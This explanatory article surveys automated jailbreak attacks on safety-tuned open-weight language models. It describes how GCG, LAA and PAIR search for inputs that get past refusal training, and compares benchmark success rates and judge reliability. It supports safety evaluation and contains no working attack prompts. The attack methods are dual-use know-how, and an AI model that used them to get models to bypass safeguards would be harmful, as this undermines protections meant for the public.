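# Why some safety-tuned language models resist automated jailbreak attacks and others do not

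## Safety tuning, refusal and automated attacks

Chat models such as Llama, Qwen and Olmo follow instructions but decline some requests, such as those for malware or help with a weapon. The extra training that teaches them to decline is called safety tuning, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-tuned model to comply anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also had effective programs that search for them. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, is an easy target for such a program because whoever runs the model can try as many inputs as their computing budget allows and can read the model's internal computations.

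Models that look equally safe in ordinary use can differ widely in how well they resist automated attacks. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave plain harmful requests to seven open-weight chat models from 2023 and 2024, including members of the Vicuna and Llama 2 families. No model complied with any of the requests. But in *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran one automated attack on models from those two families, and it worked for 69% of requests against Vicuna and for none against Llama 2.

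### From text predictor to chat model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text instead of answering it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a quiz question, which a base model may well follow with another quiz question because quiz questions tend to come in lists. The pretraining objective favours refusal only insofar as the training text contains people refusing things.

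Post-training is everything that happens after base training, and it is comparatively short. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an unusually open case, since the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate checkpoints for every stage. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference optimization and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) traces that order to *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe that listed safety among its core skills, alongside mathematics and coding.

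In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model trains on prompts paired with good replies and learns to imitate the replies. Some pairs consist of a harmful request and a refusal. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on about 2.27 million examples in this stage. Roughly 90,000 of them (4%) came from safety datasets, and another company's model, DeepSeek R1, generated the replies.

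Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons between replies instead of giving it a single reply to copy. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model toward answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on preferred and rejected replies, without a reward model. For a harmful request, the preferred reply would be a refusal and the rejected one would comply. Olmo 3's developers used safety prompts in both SFT and preference optimization, according to the data tables that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces.

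The last training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether, for example, a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Refusals can rarely be checked this way, so RLVR mostly teaches things other than refusal.

Most of the refusing seems to arrive with SFT. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gave 60 harmful prompts to successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small model of the previous generation. The base model hardly refused. The SFT checkpoint and every later one refused nearly all the prompts. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, saw a similar drop in Olmo 3 7B, though they counted unsafe answers and not refusals. On a benchmark called SORRY-Bench the rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% for the finished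 Instruct model. (The 39% does not mean that the base model refused the rest. Text that wanders off the question is not unsafe either.)

Neither comparison isolates SFT as the cause, because each checkpoint differs from the previous one in both data and method. Pretraining also affects refusal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that including safety-related text in the last stretch of pretraining reduced how much refusal a model later lost during DPO.

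### Refusing under attack

All of these rates measure how often models refuse plainly worded harmful requests, which are typical inputs. Robustness concerns the worst input an attacker can find with a given kind of access and number of tries, so a claim of robustness means little unless it includes both. There is no strong reason to expect a model that refuses plain requests to also resist automated attacks, because fine-tuning examples mostly cover requests as people phrase them, perhaps with some known jailbreaks, while an automated search can try inputs that no person would write.

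*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brought this gap to wide attention. Until then, jailbreaks had mostly required human ingenuity, and some researchers had reported that they could not make automatic search reliable. Zou and colleagues introduced a reliable search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). A single piece of added text that they optimized over 25 harmful requests also worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna 7B and 84% of those to Llama 2 7B.

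The most noticed result was that the optimized text also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of 388 harmful requests when asked plainly, and with 86.6% when the researchers tried several of the optimized texts and counted any success. GPT-4 went from 8.0% to 46.9%, and Claude 2 from zero to only 2.1%. The researchers suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models on which they had optimized the text, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also pointed to a discouraging precedent in computer vision, where, after years of work on similar attacks, practitioners almost never used the best defences, which were slow and reduced accuracy. The models tested are long out of date, but GCG remains a standard attack.

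### What each attack needs and what it looks for

GCG adds text to a request. It needs the model's gradients, which indicate how the output would shift if the input changed slightly, and therefore it needs the weights. Write $x$ for the whole input, including the added text, and $y^\star = (y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_H)$ for an opening of the reply, chosen in advance, in which the model agrees to help. GCG searches for added text that makes this quantity small:

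$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^\star \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\left(y^\star_i \mid x, y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_{i-1}\right)$$

The loss is the negative log-probability of the agreeing opening. It falls from about 9.2 when the model gives that opening a probability of one in ten thousand to about 0.7 when the probability is one in two.

The formula has no term for harm. Zou and colleagues had two reasons for not targeting the harmful content itself. A request has many possible compliant answers, and the model might be unlikely to produce the one chosen as the target anyway. That target would also fit only one request, and they wanted attack text that worked across many. Targeting an agreeing opening avoids both problems. The opening can stand in for compliance because a model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so once a reply has begun by agreeing,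 the most likely continuation is the content it agreed to provide.

Safety tuning itself may make the opening of a reply such a good target. Labunets observes that refusals in safety datasets often start with the same few words, and Latif and colleagues cite earlier findings that alignment can affect mainly the first tokens of a reply. If refusal depends largely on how a reply begins, an attacker who controls the beginning removes much of it. However, a low loss on the opening doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because the model can agree and then produce something useless, or the added text can obscure the original request so that the model agrees to something else.

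LAA, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use gradients. The attacker sees only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output tokens, so Park and colleagues class LAA as a gray-box attack. Those probabilities show whether a change in the prompt has made the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing. Some commercial services return them, so the attack can also be used against some models that people cannot download.

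*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, an attack that needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. It was inspired by social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up secrets. A second language model rewrites the request, reads the target's reply, and rewrites again. The resulting prompts are in ordinary readable language, often using a pretext or a role to play, whereas GCG tends to produce gibberish. Unlike GCG, PAIR scores the complete reply instead of using its opening as a proxy for compliance, but it depends on the scorer being accurate.

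A fixed template is hand-written text with a slot for the request. It is the same for every model, so it involves no search. In the JailbreakBench tests, the most popular template at the time worked for 90% of requests to Vicuna and for none to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against that template. Developers can train a model against a template they have seen, but a search can find new text for each target. Text that an attacker optimizes on one model and reuses on another, as Zou and colleagues did, comes from a search but acts as a fixed template against the second model.

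Costs differ by orders of magnitude. The last two columns give average queries per request in the tests of Chao and colleagues for JailbreakBench.

| Attack | Access | What the search looks for | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Prompts and replies | No search | Not counted | Not counted |
| PAIR | Prompts and replies | A rewording that yields a compliant reply | 34 | 88 |
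| LAA | Output probabilities | Text that makes an agreeing opening likelier | 2 | 25 |
| GCG | Weights and gradients | Text that makes an agreeing opening likelier | 256,000 | 256,000 |

The LAA figures flatter it. They leave out the queries that went into preparing its prompt template and its starting text.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). For $N$ harmful requests $P_1, \dots, P_N$, let $R_i$ be the most compliant reply that the attack obtained for request $P_i$, and let $J$ be a judge that returns 1 for harmful compliance and 0 for anything else. Then

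$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(P_i, R_i)$$

Suppose an attack makes five attempts at each of 100 requests, and 60 of the 500 replies comply, spread over 40 of the requests. The attack success rate (ASR) is 40% if a request counts as a success when at least one attempt at it works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading here, because the rate counts goals met rather than attacks that worked. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines ASR over individual attack prompts, which would give 12% for the same results.

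The judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, matters as much as the formula. It can be a person, but it is nearly always software because there are thousands of replies to read. The simplest judges search for stock refusal phrases and count a success when they find none. Others are classifiers trained for the task, or general language models given grading instructions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) stresses that different judges use different definitions of success, so two of them can disagree about the same reply even when both are working correctly. For example, they may disagree about a reply that agrees to help but offers only generalities, or one that refuses and then helps anyway. Mazeika and colleagues tested classifiers on replies that refuse and then help, as well as on harmless paragraphs and harmful answers to a different request, and many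 commonly used classifiers did badly.

For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and replies. A phrase-matching judge agreed with the experts 56% of the time and marked 64% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each agreed about 90% of the time. A poor judge can make an attack that rarely works look successful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks using languages with little training data had a mean ASR of 96.0% when scored by phrase matching and 2.7% when scored by a language-model judge. Presumably many of the replies were unhelpful, garbled, or refusals in words that the phrase matcher did not check for.

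Even a fairly good judge can distort a comparison between models. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the expected measurement is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems, each with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system's replies, the judge marks 76% of successful attacks ($t = 0.76$) and 16% of failed ones ($f = 0.16$) as successes, so the measured ASR is 46%. On the second system's replies, these rates are 90% ($t = 0.9$) and 30% ($f = 0.3$), so the measured ASR is 60%. The first system therefore appears 14 points safer, although the two are equally vulnerable.

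## How far apart the models are

A judge's errors can shift a comparison between two models by ten or twenty points, but model families often differ by much more. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) gave an early, broad view of these differences by testing 18 attacks against 33 models and defences.

### HarmBench

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours for an attack to elicit. Two hundred are self-contained requests, 100 come with supporting text (such as a person's details, for use in a manipulative email), 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 110 include an image. Earlier papers on attacks mostly used their own requests and settings, which made their results hard to compare. With phrase-matching judges, changing the maximum reply length could change the ASR by up to 30%, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length. They also trained a single classifier to judge all replies except those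 to copyright requests, and it agreed with human labels 93% of the time.

These are the success rates, in percent, on the 200 self-contained requests:

| Model | Plain request | Human-written templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 28.4 | 58.0 | 79.5 |
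| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 31.5 | 51.5 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 47.5 | 65.5 | 90.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5 | 46.9 | 59.0 | 87.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0 | 51.9 | 69.5 | 56.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 88.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 83.4 | 70.0 | 90.5 |

Some of these models had little resistance even without an attack. Zephyr complied with 83% of plain requests because its developers had fine-tuned it to be helpful but not to avoid harm. PAIR succeeded less often against Zephyr than plain requests did, presumably because some rewordings drifted away from the original request. Comparing Llama 2 with Qwen is more useful because both refused most plain requests. Qwen 7B complied with 7% of them and Llama 2 7B with none, yet GCG succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Qwen and 34.5% of those to Llama 2. A model that refuses more plain requests can still be more vulnerable to an attack. Vicuna 7B complied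 with about half as many plain requests as Orca 2 7B, but GCG succeeded far more often against Vicuna.

Mazeika and colleagues compared six families with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family, at least when every model faced the same attack settings. Average attack success rates were stable within families and varied widely between them. Results for a single attack could still differ within a family. PAIR, for example, succeeded on 38% of requests to Baichuan 2 7B and 66% of those to Baichuan 2 13B. Copyright requests were an exception to the finding on size, since the largest models complied more often. The researchers suspected that smaller models could not reproduce the text.

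The gap between families also depends on the kind of request. On requests with supporting text, GCG succeeded 58% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 80% against Vicuna 7B, a gap of 22 points, compared with 55 on self-contained requests. No model resisted every attack. Even the benchmark's own adversarially trained model, against which GCG never succeeded on self-contained requests, complied with 57.5% of them under PAIR.

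### Later models

The models in HarmBench date from 2023 and early 2024. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used HarmBench's requests to test ten models released between 2023 and 2025 against 13 attacks. One of these attacks, GPTFuzzer, produces variations on hand-written templates. Success rates are again in percent, and the last column averages all 13 attacks.

| Model | PAIR | GPTFuzzer | LAA | Average |
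|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0 | 23.0 | 97.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.0 | 87.5 | 96.0 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.0 | 88.5 | 99.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 80.0 | 56.0 | 95.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.5 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 54.5 | 64.0 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 14.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 23.2 |
| o1-mini (closed) | 16.5 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 |

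Llama 3 8B was the most robust of the five open-weight models on average, but LAA succeeded on more than 90% of requests to every one of them. The open-weight models look about equally weak if tested only with LAA, whereas Llama 3 looks exceptionally robust if tested only with GPTFuzzer. LAA almost never worked on the three closed models, but this result is not directly comparable because LAA depends on output probabilities that a closed service may withhold, and the developer can also put filters around the model. ReNeLLM, an attack that disguises a request as a harmless task, still succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the closed models.

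Xu and colleagues interpret their results as a leap in robustness among recent models, which they attribute to reasoning about safety rules before answering, heavy testing by outsiders, and layered safeguards. Their figures only partly support this. Qwen3 235B, released in 2025, had an average attack success rate of 61.8%, slightly worse than the 59.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023.

The widest spread appears in *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent comparison that scored 121 models on three jailbreak tests. The tests are PAIR; Jailbroken, which uses manipulative instructions and role-play; and Cipher, which hides requests in codes such as Base64. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model resisted, so higher numbers are safer.

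| Model | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 88 | 99.8 | 88.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 72 | 99.6 | 91.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47 | 98.3 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 83.1 | 61.1 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 96.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 78.7 | 62.7 |

All seven models had perfect scores on a separate set of 100 simple harmful prompts, but under PAIR they ranged from almost complete resistance to almost none. Most of them scored about the same on the Jailbroken test. Phi-4, Microsoft's small open model, resisted 96% of the Jailbroken attacks but only 10% of PAIR's. Good results against known tricks are therefore weak evidence that a model will resist PAIR.

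The five Qwen3.5 models from 4 to 122 billion parameters each resisted between 97% and 99% of PAIR attacks, compared with 96% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best closed model in the comparison. The smallest Qwen3.5 models did much worse. Averaged over the three tests, the 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 54.5 and the 2-billion one 62.8, against 98.6 for the 4-billion one. HarmBench's finding about size may therefore not hold below 7 billion parameters, the smallest size it tested. In Google's Gemma 3 family, however, scores changed little with size, from 53.5 at 1 billion parameters to 48.0 at 27 billion. Very small models are also hard to score on such tests, because a model that cannot decode a cipher will resist attacks written in it regardless of its safety training.

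Deniz and colleagues assumed an attacker who can send any number of queries but has no access to weights or gradients, so their scores don't show how Qwen3.5 would fare against GCG, which uses gradients. There seems to be no published test of Qwen3.5 against any gradient-guided attack. The nearest evidence concerns the older Qwen2.5. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used GCG to optimize a single piece of added text over 25 harmful requests. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the replies scored 0.05 for Qwen2.5 14B, 0.03 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B.

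The Qwen models agreed to help and then wrote about something else, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. Because they did not refuse, this result is not clear evidence of strong resistance. A search might do better if it started fresh for each request or checked whether the reply was on topic. In Xu and colleagues' results, LAA succeeded on 96% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B and 95% of those to Qwen3 235B, which is also some reason for caution about the Qwen line.

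### From one release to the next

There is little sign that each new release in a model line is harder to break than the last. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models against 19 attacks and found no consistent improvement with release date. Newer models varied more in robustness than older ones, and some Qwen3 models did worse than Qwen2.5. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Liu and colleagues, that updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen do not consistently improve adversarial robustness.

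The resistance of Meta's Llama models has stayed flat or declined across versions, depending on the attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports GCG success rates of 24% for Llama 2 and 27% for Llama 3, against 97% for Vicuna. It groups GCG with attacks that transfer between models, so some of the attack text may have been found by searching on other models. Averaged over Deniz and colleagues' three tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.4, Llama 3.3 70B 47.8 and a Llama 4 model 56.4.

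PAIR succeeded less often against older Llama models than against Qwen models, but the order has reversed with newer models. In HarmBench the attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 58% of those to Qwen 7B. In Xu and colleagues' tests the rates were 37% for Llama 3 8B and 51% for Qwen2.5 7B. In aiXamine they were 98% for Llama 3.3 70B and 1% for Qwen3.5 27B. The rates should not be read as a trend across studies, because the three groups used different attacker models, judges and requests. Such differences can have a large effect. In aiXamine, PAIR succeeded on 95% of requests to GPT-4o, but Shen and colleagues report an average success rate below 3% for the same model across 19 attacks, counting only replies that received the judge's highest score. Within each study, though, the Llama and Qwen models faced the same test, so their order can be compared. A family's reputation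 for robustness may therefore be out of date within a release or two.

The best evidence that a newer model can be less resistant than its predecessor in the same line comes from Gemma. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran the same automated search against one model from each of four generations. The search keeps the most effective attack it finds for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of these attacks that obtain a harmful reply, was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

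Mitra ran each model only three times and does not claim statistical significance. The judge was a small model, and a larger one confirmed 74% of its harmful verdicts. But every run on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. The aiXamine scores follow the same pattern, with Gemma 3 27B lowest at 48.0, compared with 67.0 for Gemma 2 27B and 73.6 for Gemma 4 31B. These three models are close in size, so parameter growth is unlikely to explain Gemma 3's lower score.

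The improvement in Gemma 4 was uneven. In Mitra's tests, the success rate for cybercrime fell from 83% to 2% between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, but for misinformation it fell only from 80% to 53%. Attacks found on earlier generations worked on Gemma 4 between 1.4% and 2.8% of the time, while attacks from a new search worked 12.3% of the time. A developer who tested a new release only with attacks saved from the previous one would therefore overestimate its robustness.

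Closed models can also become less resistant to attacks when they are updated. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 resisted matched attacks markedly better than Claude Opus 4.8, but that most of that improvement disappeared in the minor update to Fable 5.1.

### Why these comparisons do not identify a cause

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than model size. Their evidence on size is good, because models within a family differed mainly in size, but their evidence on data and procedures is weaker, because nobody varied these factors one at a time. Llama, Qwen and Gemma differ in their pretraining text, safety examples, training methods, order of training stages, chat template (the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's) and often default system prompt. A comparison between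 families changes all of these at once.

HarmBench's main results cover 20 existing open-weight text models, but these belong to only about 11 families, and members of a family behave alike. Llama 2 is the only family for which GCG succeeded on fewer than half of the self-contained requests. The 20 models therefore provide close to a single example of resistance to GCG, and anything peculiar to Llama 2 could explain it. Plausible causes include Meta's several rounds of manual attack and retraining, the particular refusals Llama 2 learned from, and the way Meta used reinforcement learning.

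The Vicuna and Orca 2 models in HarmBench began from the same pretrained weights as the Llama 2 chat models. Against the 7-billion-parameter versions, GCG succeeded on 34.5% of requests to Llama 2, 56% to Orca 2 and 90% to Vicuna. Pretraining cannot account for those differences, so they must come from later training or the way the models run. Many explanations remain possible, since three separate teams fine-tuned the models with different data and aims.

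Deniz and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison by testing distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.4 on their jailbreak tests, and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 43.9. They report a larger drop for the same pair, from 56.9 to 2.6, but that test measures the effect of small wording changes in tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment, not resistance to jailbreaks. Even the jailbreak comparison is not fully controlled, because distillation introduced new training data and a new style of written reasoning at the same time.

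The cause of the dip in Gemma 3 is also unclear. It was the first Gemma generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects that this change disrupted earlier safety training. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and did better, so image input does not necessarily make a model fragile. Mitra lists other explanations that the data cannot rule out, including a different mix of training data, a change in preference optimization, and greater capability, which could give the search more to exploit. Google has not released the training details needed to tell these explanations apart.

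To isolate a cause, researchers need models that start from the same checkpoint and differ in one respect, such as whether the safety examples include known jailbreaks. They also have to use the same template, system prompt, attack and judge for each model, and repeat the attack, because chance alone can produce large differences. Mitra's three runs on the same Gemma 2 model gave success rates from 9.7% to 30.6%. Few developers release matched pairs of models, but researchers can train their own, for instance from the Olmo 3 checkpoints.

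## How much of the difference comes from the test

Llama 2 7B is the usual example of a robust open-weight model, but published success rates for GCG against it range from 2% to 84%. The weights are the same in every case, so the spread comes from how researchers ran and scored the attack. Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) report the lowest figure in *Bag of Tricks*, from a set of tests called JailTrickBench. Like several other groups, they took requests from AdvBench, the 520 harmful requests Zou and colleagues used when they introduced GCG.

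| Test | Requests | Judge | GCG success on Llama 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench, one text for all | Phrase matching | 84 |
| Mazeika and colleagues (HarmBench) | 200 self-contained, a new text for each | Trained classifier | 34.5 |
| Mazeika and colleagues (HarmBench) | The same 200, shared text | Trained classifier | 20 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Phrase matching | 34 |
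| Nguyen and colleagues | The same 50 | Qwen3 30B with written criteria | 18 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same 50 | Fine-tuned classifier | 4 |
| Chao and colleagues (JailbreakBench) | 100 from several sources | Llama 3 70B | 3 |
| Xu, Liu and Liu | AdvBench | GPT-4 | 2 |

### Why GCG scored 3% in one benchmark and 34.5% in another

HarmBench and JailbreakBench disagree by a factor of ten about the same attack on the same model. (HarmBench's headline figure is 31.8%, which averages over requests with supporting text and requests for copyrighted material as well.)

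Differences in the requests probably explain little of this gap. JailbreakBench's requests are self-contained, and GCG did slightly better on HarmBench's self-contained requests than its average on that benchmark. Also, 27 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests came from HarmBench and a competition that preceded it. If GCG had succeeded on those 27 as often as it did in HarmBench, it would have had about nine successes on them alone, but it had three across all 100 requests.

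A small search budget does not explain the difference either. The JailbreakBench search tried 256,000 candidate inputs per request. Nguyen and colleagues allowed half as many, and the attack's success rate was at least 3% under all three of their judges.

The judges may account for part of the gap. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), names Llama 3 70B as the judge of JailbreakBench's attack results. When Chao and colleagues compared judges, Llama 3 70B wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless cases and HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged 26.8%, so some attacks that counted as successes in HarmBench might not have counted in JailbreakBench. But HarmBench's classifier flagged none of Llama 2 7B's replies to plain requests, so the extra false alarms would have to come from the strange, half-compliant replies that attacks produce.

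The target model's setup may also explain some of the difference. JailbreakBench specifies system prompts and chat templates, and both can affect how often an attack succeeds. In JailTrickBench, a system prompt with a safety reminder cut PAIR's success rate against Llama 2 7B from 16% to zero. AutoDAN, an attack that evolves hand-written jailbreaks by selection and recombination, succeeded 14% of the time against Llama 3 8B with the model's own template and 68% of the time when Xu, Liu and Liu replaced it with a generic one.

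PAIR also succeeded less often in JailbreakBench (0%) than in HarmBench (7.5%), which is consistent with the difference coming from the judge or the target's setup rather than from GCG. But the share due to each cause remains unknown without a run of one benchmark under the other's settings.

HarmBench measured the effect of one design choice by varying it while keeping the requests and the judge the same. GCG can search for a new text for each request or for a single text that works on many requests. Using a single text lowered the success rate from 90% to 85.2% on Vicuna 7B, and from 36% to 5.5% on Llama 2 70B. The gap between these two models was therefore 54 points with separate texts and about 80 points with a shared one.

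Zou and colleagues also used shared text, so sharing cannot explain why their 84% is so high. The phrase-matching judge and repetition in AdvBench are more likely reasons. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours among AdvBench's requests, so many of the "new" requests in a test will closely resemble those used in the search.

### Other attacks on the same model

In JailbreakBench, LAA succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama 2 7B, while GCG succeeded on 3% with the same model, requests and judge. GCG's low success rate therefore reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of Llama 2.

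LAA puts each request into a carefully written template, and on Llama 2 it started from added text that had already worked on other requests to that model. GCG usually starts from meaningless filler instead.

The difference in attack success rate between Llama 2 and Vicuna in JailbreakBench disappears if each model is scored by the best attack against it. LAA reached 90% on Llama 2, and the popular fixed template reached 90% on Vicuna. But LAA still needed about twelve times as many queries for Llama 2 as for Vicuna.

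JailTrickBench and HarmBench disagree about which attacks work on Llama 2 7B:

| Attack | HarmBench (%) | JailTrickBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 34.5 | 2 |
| AutoDAN | 0.5 | 32 |

The model would appear robust on one benchmark if tested only with GCG, and on the other if tested only with AutoDAN. Some attacks use a second language model to write or revise prompts, and differences in that model's strength may partly explain such disagreements. In one JailTrickBench comparison, replacing Vicuna 13B with GPT-4 in that role raised the success rate from 8% to 30%. Mainly to save money, Mazeika and colleagues used an open model, Mixtral, in place of the closed models that some attacks originally used.

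A third result from JailTrickBench is harder to reconcile with Llama 2's reputation for resisting attacks. AmpleGCG, a language model trained to write the kind of added text that GCG searches for, succeeded on 50% of AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B but only 18% to Vicuna 13B. With the same requests and judge, GCG succeeded on 2% for Llama 2. Evidently there is plenty of text that breaks Llama 2, but GCG failed to find it.

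Still, the test accounts for only part of the difference. Xu, Liu and Liu also ran PAIR at three strengths against Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B, giving both models a safety system prompt and their default templates. With GPT-4 writing the prompts and a larger budget, PAIR's success rate rose from 18% to 80% against Vicuna but stayed at zero against Llama 2. These figures rely on GPT-4 to judge the replies. A phrase-matching judge would have put the success rate at 86% against Vicuna and 50% against Llama 2, which still leaves Vicuna much less resistant.

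### Judges, reply length and repeated tries

A judge's errors cancel out of a comparison only if they affect both models equally. Nguyen and colleagues judged GCG's results in three ways, and the distance between the models changed each time:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B (%) | Vicuna 7B (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 34 | 90 | 56 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 4 | 36 | 32 |
| Qwen3 30B with written criteria | 18 | 34 | 16 |

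For PAIR, even the models' ranking depended on the judge. The fine-tuned classifier gave 60% for Llama 2 and 44% for Vicuna, while Qwen3 gave 8% and 34%. Averaged over all eight attacks, Vicuna was the most vulnerable model with every judge. With 50 requests and a single run, individual results can easily be off by several points, but sampling error is unlikely to turn 56 points into 16.

The researchers also looked at the replies the judges were scoring. The attack that uses languages with little training data had almost total success when measured by phrase matching, but 31 of Vicuna's 50 final replies merely translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

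Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found a case in which the judge mattered less. On AdvBench, phrase matching gave attack success rates of 93.3% for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 68.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, while GPT-4o gave 62.6% and 39.9%. Both rates fell by about 30 points, so the gap between the models only narrowed from about 25 points to 23. Changing the requests had more effect. On a set of harmful coding requests, also judged by GPT-4o, the rates were 66.1% for Qwen and 63.4% for Llama, a gap of less than 3 points.

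The limit on reply length, which changed success rates by up to 30 points in HarmBench, is a problem mainly for phrase matching, probably because a short limit cuts off late refusals. A model may restate the question, start an answer and then decline. A judge given only the beginning finds no refusal phrase and counts the attack as a success. With a long limit, the judge can wrongly count a refusal if a model gives the harmful answer but ends with a stock phrase on the judge's list. The limit affects a wordy model more than one that refuses in its first sentence, so the choice of limit can favour one model over another.

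The number of tries matters even when nobody rewrites the request. If each try has an independent probability $p$ of success, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% for one try to about 60% for 90 tries. Similarly, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of refusals will flag at least one refusal in ten independent tries for 40% of the requests.

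Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with 50 plain harmful requests. The model complied with none when it answered each request once. They then sampled 100 replies to each request at a common default setting for randomness, and Qwen3 labeled at least one reply harmful for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the share at 42%. Phrase matching put it at 100%, partly because some replies were incoherent.

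Changing the budget can also reverse comparisons between attacks. On Vicuna, repeated rewriting beat a fixed fictional scenario by 64% to 32%. When the researchers limited both attacks to five replies per request, the scenario won by 66% to 16%. The limit also reduced the number of separate starting points for rewriting, so the number of replies may not be the only cause. When a benchmark runs each attack at its usual budget, differences in the results can come from the budgets as well as the attacks.

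### Why a failed search is weak evidence

A successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable, provided the judge is right, but a failed attack shows only that one search did not find a working input. Measured success rates are therefore lower bounds on what a better attack could achieve, and comparing them does not determine which model is safer. If GCG succeeds 3% of the time on one model and 80% on another, the first model could still have the higher worst-case rate.

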